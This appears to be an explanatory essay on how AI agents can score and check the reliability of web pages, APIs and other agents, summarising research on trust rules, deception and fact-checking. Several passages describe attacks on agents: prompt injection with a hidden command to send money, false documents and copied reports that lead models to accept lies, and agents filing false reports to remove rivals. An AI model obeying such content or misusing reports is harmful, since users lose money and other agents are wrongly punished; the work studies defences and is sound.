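If regaining trust always takes the same number of honest answers, an attacker can keep lying and recovering forever. The obvious remedy is to require more honest answers each time. Salehi-Abari and White prove that under their scheme, AER, the number needed to regain a given score increases with every cycle and has no upper limit, so no fixed cycle works forever. A source can still regain trust, but more slowly after several lies.

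Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested the idea on language models. Their agents competed in three simulated settings, a social media market, a contest between chatbot services and a shared fishery, and could report one another for breaking the rules. Half of the agents were bad actors, and many of these filed false reports to get rid of competitors. The source to be scored was the agent making the report. After v valid and f false reports, its score was

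(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + penalty)

For an agent that had filed f false reports, the penalty was f under the plain rule, 3f under a fixed asymmetric rule, and 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f) under an escalating rule. A new agent starts at 2/3, the score at which one report is enough to trigger a check of the accused. An agent that files 300 reports can stay at or above 2/3 with about 100 false ones under the plain rule, about 43 under the fixed asymmetric rule, and about 10 under the escalating rule.

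The escalating rule did better than the plain one in 10 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor, and it ranked first or second among the five mechanisms in 11. A harsher mechanism removed any agent whose report failed a check, so it couldn't distinguish an honest mistake from a campaign of misuse. It did very well when the bad actors had explicit instructions to misuse reports. In the chatbot contest, it scored 6.83 against those bad actors, compared with 1.83 for the escalating rule, on a measure where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. When the bad actors in the same contest were models that had picked up bad behaviour from unrelated training data, the harsher mechanism scored 0.72, worse than chance, and the escalating rule scored 2.39.

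Escalation has the same weakness, but it takes longer to appear. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under their escalating rule, the score of any agent with a constant error rate above zero eventually falls to zero. By their formula, a reporter that is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, which is probably too short for this decline to do much damage. An agent that calls the same API hundreds of times a day would see the decline within a week. The agent could let old errors expire, but an attacker could then wait for its own errors to expire.

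### Punishment when honest sources make mistakes

Honest mistakes also weaken deterrence. A source that expects exclusion sooner or later, however honest it is, has less to lose by lying today. The effect is easiest to calculate for permanent exclusion, which game theorists call a grim trigger. An honest source with error rate e keeps its place after each period with probability 1 − e, so δ(1 − e) takes the place of δ, and the largest gain the agent can deter is

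gδ(1 − e) ÷ (1 − δ(1 − e))

With g = 1, δ = 0.95 and e = 0.05, this ceiling is 9.3 instead of 19. Fifteen periods of exclusion were enough to deter a gain of 10 when honest sources never erred, but now no exclusion is long enough. If the agent excludes a source for 15 periods after every error, it can use an honest source for only 20 of every 35 periods.

Game theorists have studied forgiveness mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate and each gains by defecting. Under permanent punishment, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. In tit for tat, a player copies the other's last move. When both players do this, one accidental defection starts alternating retaliation that lasts until another mistake interrupts it. Generous tit for tat ends the retaliation by leaving some defections unpunished, at random so that the other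 player can't count on forgiveness. In contrite tit for tat, a player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating, and both then return to cooperation.

An agent can apply generosity with a simple rule. It ignores a random third of the errors it catches and permanently excludes the source for any other. An honest source with a 5 percent error rate then lasts 30 claims on average instead of 20, but the ceiling on deterrence drops from 9.3 to 7.4.

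Contrition is harder to apply to sources. The nearest equivalent is a source that admits the error, corrects it and accepts a period in which the agent checks everything it provides. An on-off attacker can do all this too, so the source must lose more during that period than it gained by lying. Contrition also fails when the agent made the mistake, because the source then has nothing to correct.

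Yang and colleagues propose a different kind of forgiveness. Their platform can't verify listings and can only count complaints, some of which satisfied buyers make by mistake. Each round, a merchant's reputation r recovers by ρ(1 − r) and falls by a penalty. If the penalty is simply c times the complaint rate, an honest merchant's reputation settles near 1 − c × (rate of mistaken complaints) ÷ ρ. With mistaken complaints at 5 percent, c = 1 and ρ = 0.1, that is only 0.5.

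One policy tested in simulated markets ignores complaints up to a level slightly above the normal rate of mistakes, about 7.5 percent in that setting, and punishes only the excess. It also makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as severe for the most trusted sellers, on the assumption that buyers examine their claims less closely. This combination gave buyers and honest sellers together a better result than any other policy tested, except an ideal one with access to the truth.

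This tolerance needs a lot of data. If an agent allows a source an error rate of 7.5 percent over 20 claims, it will still punish a source with a true error rate of 5 percent about 25 percent of the time, purely by chance. Over 200 claims, that falls to about 4 percent. The method therefore works better for an API than for a website the agent seldom checks. It also doesn't protect against a single very valuable lie, which barely changes the error rate.

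### How people lose and regain trust

Defenders of asymmetric rules can point out that people seem to use them. The best-known statement of the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create is Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). In the study Slovic used as evidence, students judged how 45 hypothetical news events about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers, and bad news had a much larger effect than good news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food. But two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found evidence that people's initial trust in an industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad.

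These ratings don't show that people follow an asymmetric rule. Under the Beta rule, too, an error lowers a good score far more than another correct claim raises it. Someone who already expects a nuclear plant to run safely learns little from a year without accidents but a lot from a cover-up.

Watching trust recover is a better test. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 participants play seven rounds of a game with a partner whose moves the experimenters fixed in advance. In each round the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it on. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. All participants saw the partner return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Half also received false promises before the first two rounds, such as an offer to return $12.

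Trust recovered when the partner had made no false promises. Among participants who received no later apology or promise, the fitted long-run probability of passing the money was about 0.89 without the false promises and about 0.52 with them, although the partner's actions were identical. The two groups were equally wary in round 3, immediately after the losses, but a gap then opened, reaching 0.15 in round 4 and 0.36 in round 6. Deception therefore slowed the recovery of trust without deepening the initial fall. A rule that applies the same slow recovery to every error would be too harsh on the partner who took the money but had promised nothing.

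Some participants received a new promise before round 3. It raised the probability of passing in that round by 0.58 among participants whose partner hadn't deceived them, but by only about 0.07 among those whose partner had. It made no significant difference in the long run in either group. An apology without a promise had no significant effect. The partner gave up nothing by making the promise, so an agent that responded to promises as the participants who hadn't been deceived did would be easy to exploit.

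The long-run figures are extrapolated from only four rounds, and the partner cheated at the start, before it had built up any trust. The design also favoured recovery, as Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they had kept their money. An agent that stops consulting a source gets no such information. For its trust to recover, the agent has to keep checking some of the source's claims without relying on them.

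## The case for asking why the source was wrong

A counting rule and an asymmetric rule both reduce a source's past to a single number, so a misprint and a fraud can lower that number by the same amount. An agent can instead treat an error as evidence about the source's type, such as careful, careless or deceptive. All three types make false claims, but at different rates and about different things, so an agent with a good idea of the type can predict where the next error is likely to occur.

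### Three types of source

Suppose an agent sorts claims into ordinary ones and profitable ones, which are high-stakes claims whose falsehood would benefit the source. The second column below gives the agent's starting probabilities, and the next two give the error rates it expects. The last two columns show what it should believe after a single error.

| Source type | Probability at the start | Errors on ordinary claims | Errors on profitable claims | Probability after one ordinary error | Probability after one profitable error |
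|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 2% | 2% | 51% | 35% |
| Careless | 0.08 | 20% | 20% | 46% | 31% |
| Deceptive | 0.02 | 5% | 90% | 3% | 35% |

The agent gets these results by multiplying each type's starting probability by its error rate, then dividing each product by their total. For an ordinary error, the products are 0.018, 0.016 and 0.001, which add up to 0.035, so the probability of the deceptive type is 0.001 ÷ 0.035, or about 3 percent. For a profitable error, it is 0.018 ÷ 0.052, or about 35 percent. The source is still nearly twice as likely to be honest as deceptive, so the agent has good reason to check its profitable claims but not to accuse it of lying.

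After the ordinary error, the agent should expect the source to be wrong on 10 percent of ordinary claims and 13 percent of profitable ones. After the profitable error, it should expect 9 percent and 38 percent. The profitable error should therefore lower the agent's trust slightly less on ordinary claims, where a deceptive source has little reason to lie, but much more on profitable ones, and a single trust score can't represent both effects.

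Ruling out deception also takes different evidence from ruling out carelessness. If the source makes an error that benefits it and then gets twenty ordinary claims right, the agent can almost rule out carelessness, but the probability of deception is still 35 percent, because a deceptive source would have got nearly all of those claims right too. One correct answer where a lie would have benefited the source lowers that probability to 6 percent.

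This makes the on-off attack much harder. In the earlier example, a source gave fifty trivial right answers and then told a lie that did 40 units of harm. An agent that reasons about types would also fall for that first lie, because the fifty answers bring the expected harm of relying on the source down to 0.96, just below the 1 unit that a check takes. After the lie, the expected harm is 6.9, and the source needs 117 more trivial right answers before the agent relies on it for such a claim again, compared with 28 under the Beta rule. If the agent assumes that deceptive sources are as accurate as careful ones on ordinary claims, it will always check such a claim, even before the first lie, however many trivial answers the source has got right.

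### Direction and correction

Careless errors should fall on both sides of a question, while deceptive ones should mostly favour the source. If 95 percent of a deceptive source's errors favour it, compared with half of a careless source's, each self-serving error multiplies the odds of deception over carelessness by 1.9, and five in a row multiply them by about 25. But an honest partisan who double-checks only unwelcome facts will produce the same pattern, so one-sided errors are good evidence of slant but much weaker evidence of lying.

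An agent can often correct for a source's slant without deciding whether the source is honest. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn to do this. In each round, participants saw how five experts at an invented news station had voted, then judged whether a blue or a green policy was better. Each expert backed the better policy 75 percent of the time at a helpful station, 50 percent at a random one and 25 percent at a lying one. At a station biased towards blue, each expert backed blue 90 percent of the time when blue was better and 50 percent of the time when green was better.

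If three of the five experts vote for blue, the probability that blue is the better policy depends on the station. It is 75 percent at the helpful station, 50 percent at the random one and 25 percent at the lying one. At the biased station it is 19 percent, because experts so biased toward blue would usually have given it more than three votes if it were better.

In the first experiment, 123 participants learned the right answer after every round. Within 28 rounds, they were betting against the lying station and doing almost as well with it as with the helpful one. The bias was harder to spot, and although participants adjusted for it on average, most treated the biased station much like the others. In the second experiment, 111 participants had to judge each station against another panel of experts, who were right 75 percent of the time. They did worse than chance with the lying station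 at first and rose only to about chance. They also showed no significant sign of having noticed the bias. An agent on the web is usually closer to the second situation, since it checks one imperfect source against another.

Schulz and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the first group's answers. These participants started out mildly trusting and learned about as fast from signs that a station was helpful as from signs that it wasn't. This counts against the idea that people naturally follow an asymmetric rule.

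How a source responds to its own error is further evidence of why it was wrong. Suppose careful sources correct an error within a week 60 percent of the time, careless ones 10 percent and deceptive ones 5 percent. After an error that benefits the source, a correction within a week then lowers the probability of deception from 35 to 7 percent, while a week of silence raises it to 44 percent. A correction counts as evidence against deception only if it comes while the error is still useful to the source. A site that misstates a candidate's record can correct it the day after the election without losing anything it gained.

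An apology is a less reliable sign. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter mentioned an allegation that the accountant had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return, either on purpose or because she didn't know the tax rules. The accountant then apologised or denied it. An apology generally did more than a denial to restore the students' belief in her integrity and their willingness to hire her when the alleged fault was ignorance, but a denial did more when it was intent. The students' ratings of her competence didn't show this pattern.

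Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what people infer from a single act. A good hitter can strike out, but a bad one seldom hits a home run, so success reveals more about competence than failure does. A dishonest act reveals more about character than an honest one, because dishonest people behave honestly whenever it suits them, while honest people don't embezzle. Admitting ignorance therefore does little damage to trust, whereas admitting fraud convinces people that the person is dishonest.

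The reasoning about honesty matches the worked example, where a profitable error is 45 times as likely from a deceptive source as from a careful one. The reasoning about competence fits difficult feats better than most factual claims. Proving a hard theorem shows real ability, but giving the right polling date shows very little, since careless sources get most dates right too. An agent also shouldn't copy the students' response to denials. A denial is easy to make, and a guilty source has as much reason to make one as an innocent source. It hurts the source only if proof turns up later. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues found that people who turned out to be guilty did better if they had apologised.

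### When a good source changes overnight

A source's type can change, although the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. A hacker can take over a careful website, its owner can sell it, and an update can break an API that had worked for years. Statisticians call the search for such changes "change-point detection". In the simplest version, the agent tracks the probability that the source has already changed. It raises this probability slightly before each claim, because the source may have changed since the last one, and updates it with Bayes' rule after checking the claim.

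Suppose a source has an error rate of 2 percent that would rise to 50 percent after a shift, and the chance of a shift before any given claim is one in a thousand. After a long run of correct claims, one error raises the probability of a shift to 5 percent. A second error immediately afterwards raises it to 57 percent, and a third to 97 percent. If a hundred correct claims separate each error from the next, the probability never gets much above 5 percent.

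Other news about the source can speed this up. If a new version number or a change of owner leads the agent to estimate a 20 percent chance of a shift, the first error afterward raises that estimate to 86 percent.

An agent that detects a shift in a source's reliability should set the old record aside instead of averaging it with the new errors, because the old record describes the source as it was before the shift. A forgetting factor has a similar effect, but it works gradually and also discards the records of sources that haven't changed. The old record can become useful again if the source recovers, as when the owners of a hacked site regain control.

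### What the error should count against

The cause of an error also determines which other claims the agent should doubt. In the table below, an endpoint is one address within an API, such as the one that returns prices.

| Likely cause | What becomes doubtful |
|---|---|
| A typing slip | Little beyond that page |
| A writer who misreads statistics | The author's other articles, on any site |
| A script that merges people with the same name | Every profile on the site |
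| An out-of-date database behind one endpoint | That endpoint, but not the provider's others |
| A bad update to the model behind an agent | Claims from that model version |
| Lack of expertise | The source's other claims on the subject |
| Intent to deceive | Anything from the same owner where a lie would pay |

An agent that distrusts too much of a source after finding an error discards good claims, but if it distrusts too little, it will run into the same fault on the next page.

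Computer scientists have developed formal methods for limiting distrust of a source to particular subjects. In an example from *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Hunter and Booth, 2015), a doctor tells a patient that she has a viral throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. A sensible patient believes the diagnosis and more or less ignores the remark about the jewel.

*Trust Graphs for Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2022) shows how a listener could learn such limits from a record of right and wrong reports. For example, someone inside a building reports whether the lights are on in rooms A and B. The four possible states are both on, only A on, only B on, and both off. A trust graph joins every pair of states with a line, and the number on the line measures how much the listener trusts the reporter to tell those two states apart. A correct report adds 1 to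 every line between a state that fits the report and a state that doesn't, and a wrong report subtracts 1.

Suppose all the lines start at 4. The reporter is then right twice about room A, wrong once about room B, and right once in saying that both lights are on. The lines between states that differ only in room A are now at 7 and 6, and those between states that differ only in room B are at 4 and 3. The listener has learned that the reporter is more reliable about room A without needing to know why.

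When the next report arrives, the listener widens it to include any state that the reporter can't be trusted to distinguish from the reported one, and then believes the most plausible of these. If a reporter who mixes up the rooms says that only B is lit, the listener may conclude just that one light is on. This is more useful than rejecting the report, but it doesn't scale. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce about a million states and 550 billion lines, and Hunter and Tadey report that their software slows down as the number of facts grows. Booth and Hunter (2018) also show in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* that sources can sometimes gain by misleading a listener who revises beliefs in this general way.

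To make up for the short records behind separate subject scores, Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, let an AI agent's score for one skill borrow from its record in related skills:

trust in a skill = sum of (w × n × o) ÷ sum of (w × n)

For each skill, n is the number of tasks the agent has done and o is its average result. The weight w is 1 for the skill in question, a smaller number β for related skills and 0 for unrelated ones. With β at 0.1, an agent that averages 0.9 over 24 note-taking tasks and 0.5 over two phone tasks gets a phone score of 3.16 ÷ 4.4, or 0.72.

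In simulations, borrowing helped when agents differed a lot from skill to skill, had short records, and tended to be good at related skills together. With one task per skill, it cut the average gap between the best agent's ability and the chosen agent's from 0.176 to 0.107. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing made the choices slightly worse.

Xia and Wang also examined the published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Picking the best agent for each app gave a success rate of 54 percent, compared with 49 percent for the best single agent. On a harder set of tasks, a graded score rose by only 0.01. Even the five-point gain may be partly luck, because the same results were used to pick the best agents and to score them.

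Borrowing also lets an attacker transfer a reputation from an easy skill to one it doesn't have. Suppose an agent has a perfect record in note-taking and has never done a phone task. Its phone score is then β × n × 1 ÷ (β × n). Because β and n cancel out, the score is 1 after a single note-taking task, and lowering β or capping the number of tasks that count doesn't help. In Xia and Wang's test on the AppWorld data, the borrowed score led the system to give phone tasks to an agent that couldn't do them, and the ability gap went from 0 to 0.94.

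The defence that worked was to refuse any borrowing for an agent with no record in the skill itself. An attacker could get around this by deliberately failing one phone task, but it then needed 64 perfect note-taking tasks to win the phone work. After two failures, even 64 weren't enough. The attack takes so little work partly because the formula has no starting assumption. If each skill began with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as under the Beta rule, the attacker would need 80 perfect note-taking tasks to reach a phone score of 0.9.

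Trust graphs and skill scores both deal with competence, which varies by subject, but dishonesty can carry over from one subject to another. An agent that fakes a payment record is a risk in any task where it could gain by faking something, even if the task has little to do with payments. An agent that keeps strictly separate trust records for each subject will be slow to notice a source that lies once in each subject.

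### Whether language models can judge motives

To apply the three-type example, an agent has to recognise which false claims would benefit the source. People often take this into account. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that people find research less credible once they learn it was privately funded.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether language models make similar allowances. According to AI Paper Notes, a site that summarises research, the models did well in controlled tests, with a correlation of about 0.9 on the study's measure of vigilance. On real sponsored content from YouTube, the correlation was below 0.2, and a simple change to the prompt raised it to only 0.31. The web pages an agent reads are more like the sponsored content than the controlled tests, so a model that can reason about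 motives when a test makes them obvious may still overlook them during a task.

Language models may also be too charitable. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had models rate the possible motives of a whistleblower. The models rated self-interest and intent to harm lower than people did, and duty and concern for others higher. Wu and Shi found that the signal for the two bad motives was just as weak in the models' internal activity, so the low ratings matched what the models represented internally. Asking a model to be more frank would therefore probably not help.

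The result of the worked example depends heavily on the starting probability of deception. If the agent starts at 2 percent, an error that profits the source raises the probability to 35 percent. The same error raises it to 12 percent if the agent starts at 0.5 percent, and to 57 percent if it starts at 5 percent. Nobody has good figures for how many websites or APIs are deceptive, and the right starting probability surely differs between a government statistics service and a site that sells supplements.

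### Deceivers that imitate honest mistakes

A deceiver that knows how the agent reasons can try to look careless. It can add harmless errors, make some of them against its own interest, correct a few promptly, and lie less often. But to match a careless source on profitable claims, the deceiver in the example has to lie on only 20 percent of them instead of 90 percent, which means giving up more than three-quarters of its lies. Even if the imitation fools the agent completely, the agent will treat the deceiver as a careless source and check any claim where an error would do more than 5 units of harm. Imitation works best for a source that needs only one lie, since it can behave perfectly until then.

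The simulations in *Lying, more or less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2020) suggest that a liar who is sometimes right can do more damage than one who is always wrong. In them, a magician picks one of eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads range from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and tosses it 500 times. Before each toss, he announces the less likely side. A listener tries to identify the coin from the tosses and announcements, and scores the magician's reliability with the counting rule.

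When the coin always lands heads, every announcement of tails is false, and the listener soon learns to believe the opposite and comes to little harm. When the coin is fair, the announcements are right half the time and the listener learns to ignore them. The lies did the most damage when the coin landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Across all the simulations with this style of lying, 19 percent of listeners never gave the true coin a probability of even one half, while every listener who ignored the magician did. When listeners who used the announcements reached the right answer, they often reached it sooner. The damage largely disappeared when the magician lied only some of the time.

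Much of this damage comes from how the listener reasons. With a 70 percent coin, the listener's trust in the magician settles near 0.3, so the listener treats each announcement of "tails" as mild evidence for a coin that favours heads. The magician says "tails" every time, so the repetition adds no information, but the listener counts it as new evidence 500 times and ends up favouring the 80 percent coin. A listener who also considered that the magician might say "tails" whatever happens would soon stop adjusting. The simulation is therefore better evidence against judging a source only by its error rate than against asking why it is wrong.

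Knowing a source's motive helps an agent tell which claims to check, because some claims are worth lying about and many aren't. The simulation leaves out this benefit because every toss in it matters equally, so a liar has no reason to save lies for particular tosses. The listener in the simulation would have gained nothing by finding out whether the magician meant to deceive. Trpin and colleagues also found almost the same damage when the magician honestly announced the more likely side each time, because the harm came from stating a probable outcome as a certainty.

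## The case for checking claims instead of scoring sources

Counting a source's errors, penalizing them and asking what caused them are all ways of using its past to predict whether its next claim will be true. An agent can often check the claim directly instead. If it checks the claims that could do serious harm if false, it needs only a rough idea of how reliable each source is, and a single caught error matters much less.

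Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, presented this as a security problem. Researchers who protect agents from hostile web pages had mostly studied prompt injection, in which a page contains a hidden command, such as an order to send money to a certain account, and the agent obeys it. Defences therefore look for commands, but a lie can achieve the same thing without one. In one of Schlichtkrull's examples, an agent shopping for flights finds a website that advertises a £100 ticket and promises to refund 90 percent of the price after three days. The agent should probably buy the ticket there if the promise is true, but if it is false, the agent would be giving its user's money to a fraud.

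An agent can't tell from a page's wording whether its claims are true. Schlichtkrull cites evidence that human experts do no better than chance at spotting deception, and that language models can imitate the style of truthful writing. A track record won't help either if the agent has never seen the site before. The agent has to look for evidence elsewhere, as a fact-checker does. Schlichtkrull wants developers to build the methods of automated fact-checking into agents as a defence.

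### From a claim to a decision

The proposed procedure has five steps:

1. Choose which claims to check. The agent can skip those with low stakes and those that cheaper evidence already settles.
2. Look for evidence in several places, including databases of earlier fact-checks, because false claims often come round again.
3. Weigh the sources, both the one that made the claim and the ones that support or contradict it.
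4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with a set policy for cases where the evidence is missing or conflicting.
5. Tell the user which claims the agent accepted or rejected, and why.

Schlichtkrull tested part of this on 19 language models. Each model saw 60 invented misleading documents, ten each about charity, finance, health, law, politics and worthless products, and decided whether to include them in a summary for a user. With no warning, the models included 61.7–98.3 percent of them. The range fell to 3.3–76.7 percent with a sentence refuting the document, to 0–50 percent with a critical note about its source, and to 0–31.7 percent with both.

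Schlichtkrull prepared the refutations and notes and gave them to the models, so the test shows that models can use the result of a check, which is easier than carrying one out. All the documents were attacks, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The results also weaken the case for doing without judgements about sources, because the note about the source helped more than the refutation in all 19 models, though this may be due to how Schlichtkrull worded the notes and refutations.

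### When a check is worth making

The earlier leaflet example followed a general rule. If a check always finds the truth and the agent can act on the result, it should check when

probability that the claim is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of the check

Under the counting rule, a source with fifty right claims falls from 0.98 to 0.96 after its first error. If a check costs 1 unit, the error has these effects:

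| Loss if the claim is wrong | Expected loss at 0.98 | Expected loss at 0.96 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Never checks |
| 33 | 0.66 | 1.32 | Starts checking after the error |
| 100 | 2.00 | 4.00 | Checks before and after |

The error changes the agent's behaviour only for claims with a loss between 25 and 50 units. For the source with two right claims, whose score falls from 0.75 to 0.60, the range is 2.5 to 4 units. Trust in this source falls much more, but the fall affects very few claims because the agent was already checking almost everything from that source.

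The best argument against putting much effort into exact trust scores is that a more exact score helps only if it changes how much the agent should check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) shows that when a tool may have got worse without the agent noticing, knowing its true state is worth nothing if the same amount of checking is best either way. When 10 or 100 units are at stake, the agent gains nothing by knowing whether the right score is 0.98 or 0.96.

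A check of a claim is also worthless if the agent will do the same thing whatever the result. Suppose an agent will lose 100 units if it acts on a claim that turns out to be wrong, and the chance of that is 4 percent. Its expected loss is 4 units. If it checks the claim but acts on it regardless, its expected loss is still 4 units, plus whatever it spent on the check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, credit this principle to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. Language models don't always follow it. In one scenario in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), six out of seven models paid for a test that cost more than it saved.

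Wang and colleagues studied facts in an agent's own memory, but their analysis applies equally to claims from a source. Their example is a shipping address that the agent stored sixty days ago. The agent might reasonably use it unchecked to send printed documents but confirm it before sending something valuable. It can also decline to send the parcel.

Suppose the address has a 4 percent chance of being wrong, declining costs 10 units, and a check costs 1 unit and gives the right answer nine times out of ten. The best choice then depends on the loss from using a wrong address:

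| Loss if the address is wrong | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 64 | Send without checking |
| About 64 to 1,920 | Check, and send only if the check confirms the address |
| Above about 1,920 | Decline without checking |

When the possible loss is 30, the agent would go ahead even after a bad result. Most of this checker's alarms are false, so a bad result raises the chance that the address is wrong to only 27 percent, and the expected loss of 8.2 is still less than the loss from declining. When the possible loss is 3,000, the agent would decline even after a good result, because the remaining chance of an error, about 0.5 percent, makes the expected loss 13.8. Higher stakes therefore justify more checking only up to a point, unless the agent can find a better checker.

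An agent that checks everything can do badly. Wang and colleagues ran an agent on 100 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, once with accurate memories and once with outdated ones.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Runs with a harmful action | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 35.5% | 19.5% | 0 |
| Always check | 11.0% | 8.5% | 5.6 |
| Check when the result is worth the cost | 28.0% | 10.0% | 2.1 |

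The policy of always checking let through only 55 percent of safe actions. Trust scores can't reveal this kind of excessive distrust, since an agent may judge every source accurately and still check far too much. The type of check also matters. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), checking a citation with a language model costs about a hundred times as much as using a rule-based tool, and is worthwhile only in a narrow range of cases, such as when false citations are common.

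### Tools that report failure after succeeding

Checking works best when the agent can look directly at the result of its own action. When an agent uses an API to make a payment, the connection may time out after the server has processed it. The agent then receives an error message even though the payment succeeded, and if it tries again, the customer pays twice. Even if the agent knows that the API's error messages are right 90 percent of the time, it still doesn't know whether this payment went through.

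In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a small program that sits between the model and its tools. When a response is unclear, the program waits briefly, then reads the record that the action should have changed. If the record has changed, it stops. If not, it repeats the action with the same identifying key, so that the server can recognise and discard a duplicate. If it can't tell, it waits and checks again.

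The check has to cover the whole result. An invoice may exist in the database without its amount, so a program that checks only whether the invoice exists would count a half-finished action as complete.

The experiment used a simulator, one model (Google's Gemini Flash-Lite) and two tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault rate. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. A comparison agent simply retried after every error.

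At the highest fault rate, checking first reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72 to 20 percent on the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent on the invoice task. Success rose from 64 to 100 percent on the customer task, while success on the invoice task was already 96 percent without checking first. Duplicates also fell at the lower fault rates, although two of the six reductions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

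A separate run of the customer task tested how much the retries contributed. Retrying without checking succeeded about 58 percent of the time, checking and then retrying about 72 percent, and checking without retrying about 80 percent. The two versions with checks may not really differ, but the result suggests most of the benefit came from checking.

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the other agent had instructions to retry without checking first and to leave out the identifying keys. A capable agent without those instructions might check anyway. The program also needs a hand-written check for every kind of action, and a check can return old data if the server is slow to show updates. The program may then repeat an action that has already worked.

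### Checks depend on other sources

To check a web page, an agent usually has to consult other web pages, and it needs to know how far to trust those. Attackers can plant false evidence where a fact-checker is likely to look. Schlichtkrull put the accuracy of the best automated fact-checkers at 60 to 65 percent on real claims, though stronger models have probably raised it since. Suppose a checker correctly judges 62 percent of true claims and 62 percent of false ones. If it rejects a claim from a source with a trust score of 0.96, the probability that the claim is false rises only from 4 to 6 percent. The agent should usually go on believing the source, but it can work this out only if it has trust scores for both the source and the checker.

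An agent also needs a trust score to decide when to check a claim. Defenders of checking can reasonably reply that a rough score is enough, and that an agent can judge a few good reference sources much more easily than the whole web. But in saying so, they concede that the agent can't stop scoring sources altogether.

### Copies are not confirmation

A second source is useful as a check only if it could have caught the first one's mistake. In the earlier committee example, a second site with a reliability of 0.8 multiplied the odds by 4 when its errors were independent and by 1 when it had copied the first. If there is a one-in-five chance that it copied, the multiplier is

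(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.84 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.3

A modest suspicion of copying therefore makes a confirmation much weaker evidence, and copying is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that at least 18.9 percent were near-copies of articles from other outlets. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

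Search agents often overlook whether the pages they cite are independent. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, suggest tracing each citation to its "evidence root", the original source of the information, and counting roots instead of pages. They applied this test to 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had already passed a check of the final answer. In 85 of them, the citations that seemed to support one another didn't come from independent roots.

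Metales and colleagues also tested how copies of a report affect whether models accept its claims, using false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6 percent of these claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. Phi4, a somewhat larger model, went from 21 to 90 percent. Identical copies had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted every false claim when the three reports had different wording. When a note said that identical reports all came from one wire story, it rejected every claim, including the true ones.

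Other experiments differ on what persuades models. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred a government source to a social media account, but switched sides when the account's claim appeared twice. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition by one source made no difference to search agents, but adding apparently distinct sources did. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), agents marked false claims as verified about equally often whether the reports came from one publisher (75.0 percent) or several dependent ones (78.3 percent). Repetition and apparently distinct sources don't show that reports are independent, since one person can write three differently worded articles for three websites.

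Agreement between agents has the same weakness. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that had all read the same feed accepted rumours more than half the time even when they decided by majority vote.

Requiring two independent reports doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a detector recognised 92 percent of lightly edited copies. If an attacker sent out ten copies, the chance that at least one would pass as a new source was therefore 1 − 0.92^10, or 57 percent, and the rule did accept 57 percent of the copied lies. It also excluded the half of all true claims that had only one independent source.

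Grouping the copies and showing a model one report from each group worked better. The share of copied lies that models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of truths they accepted fell by at most about 4 points. A detector that compared wording missed every article that a language model had rewritten, but one that looked for new names, dates and numbers caught 81 to 91 percent of them. The second detector caught only 17 percent of the cases in which two real news articles drew on the same source. No test for copying can expose sources that agree in advance to tell the same lie.

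### Claims that can't wait

Some claims require a decision before any independent evidence exists. Schlichtkrull's models were most vulnerable to fake charities, passing along 99.5 percent of the documents about them on average. People give the most right after a disaster, when a real relief fund may be as new and as poorly documented as a fake one. An agent can wait, decline, or use what it knows about the people behind the fund, but the last option relies on a source's record.

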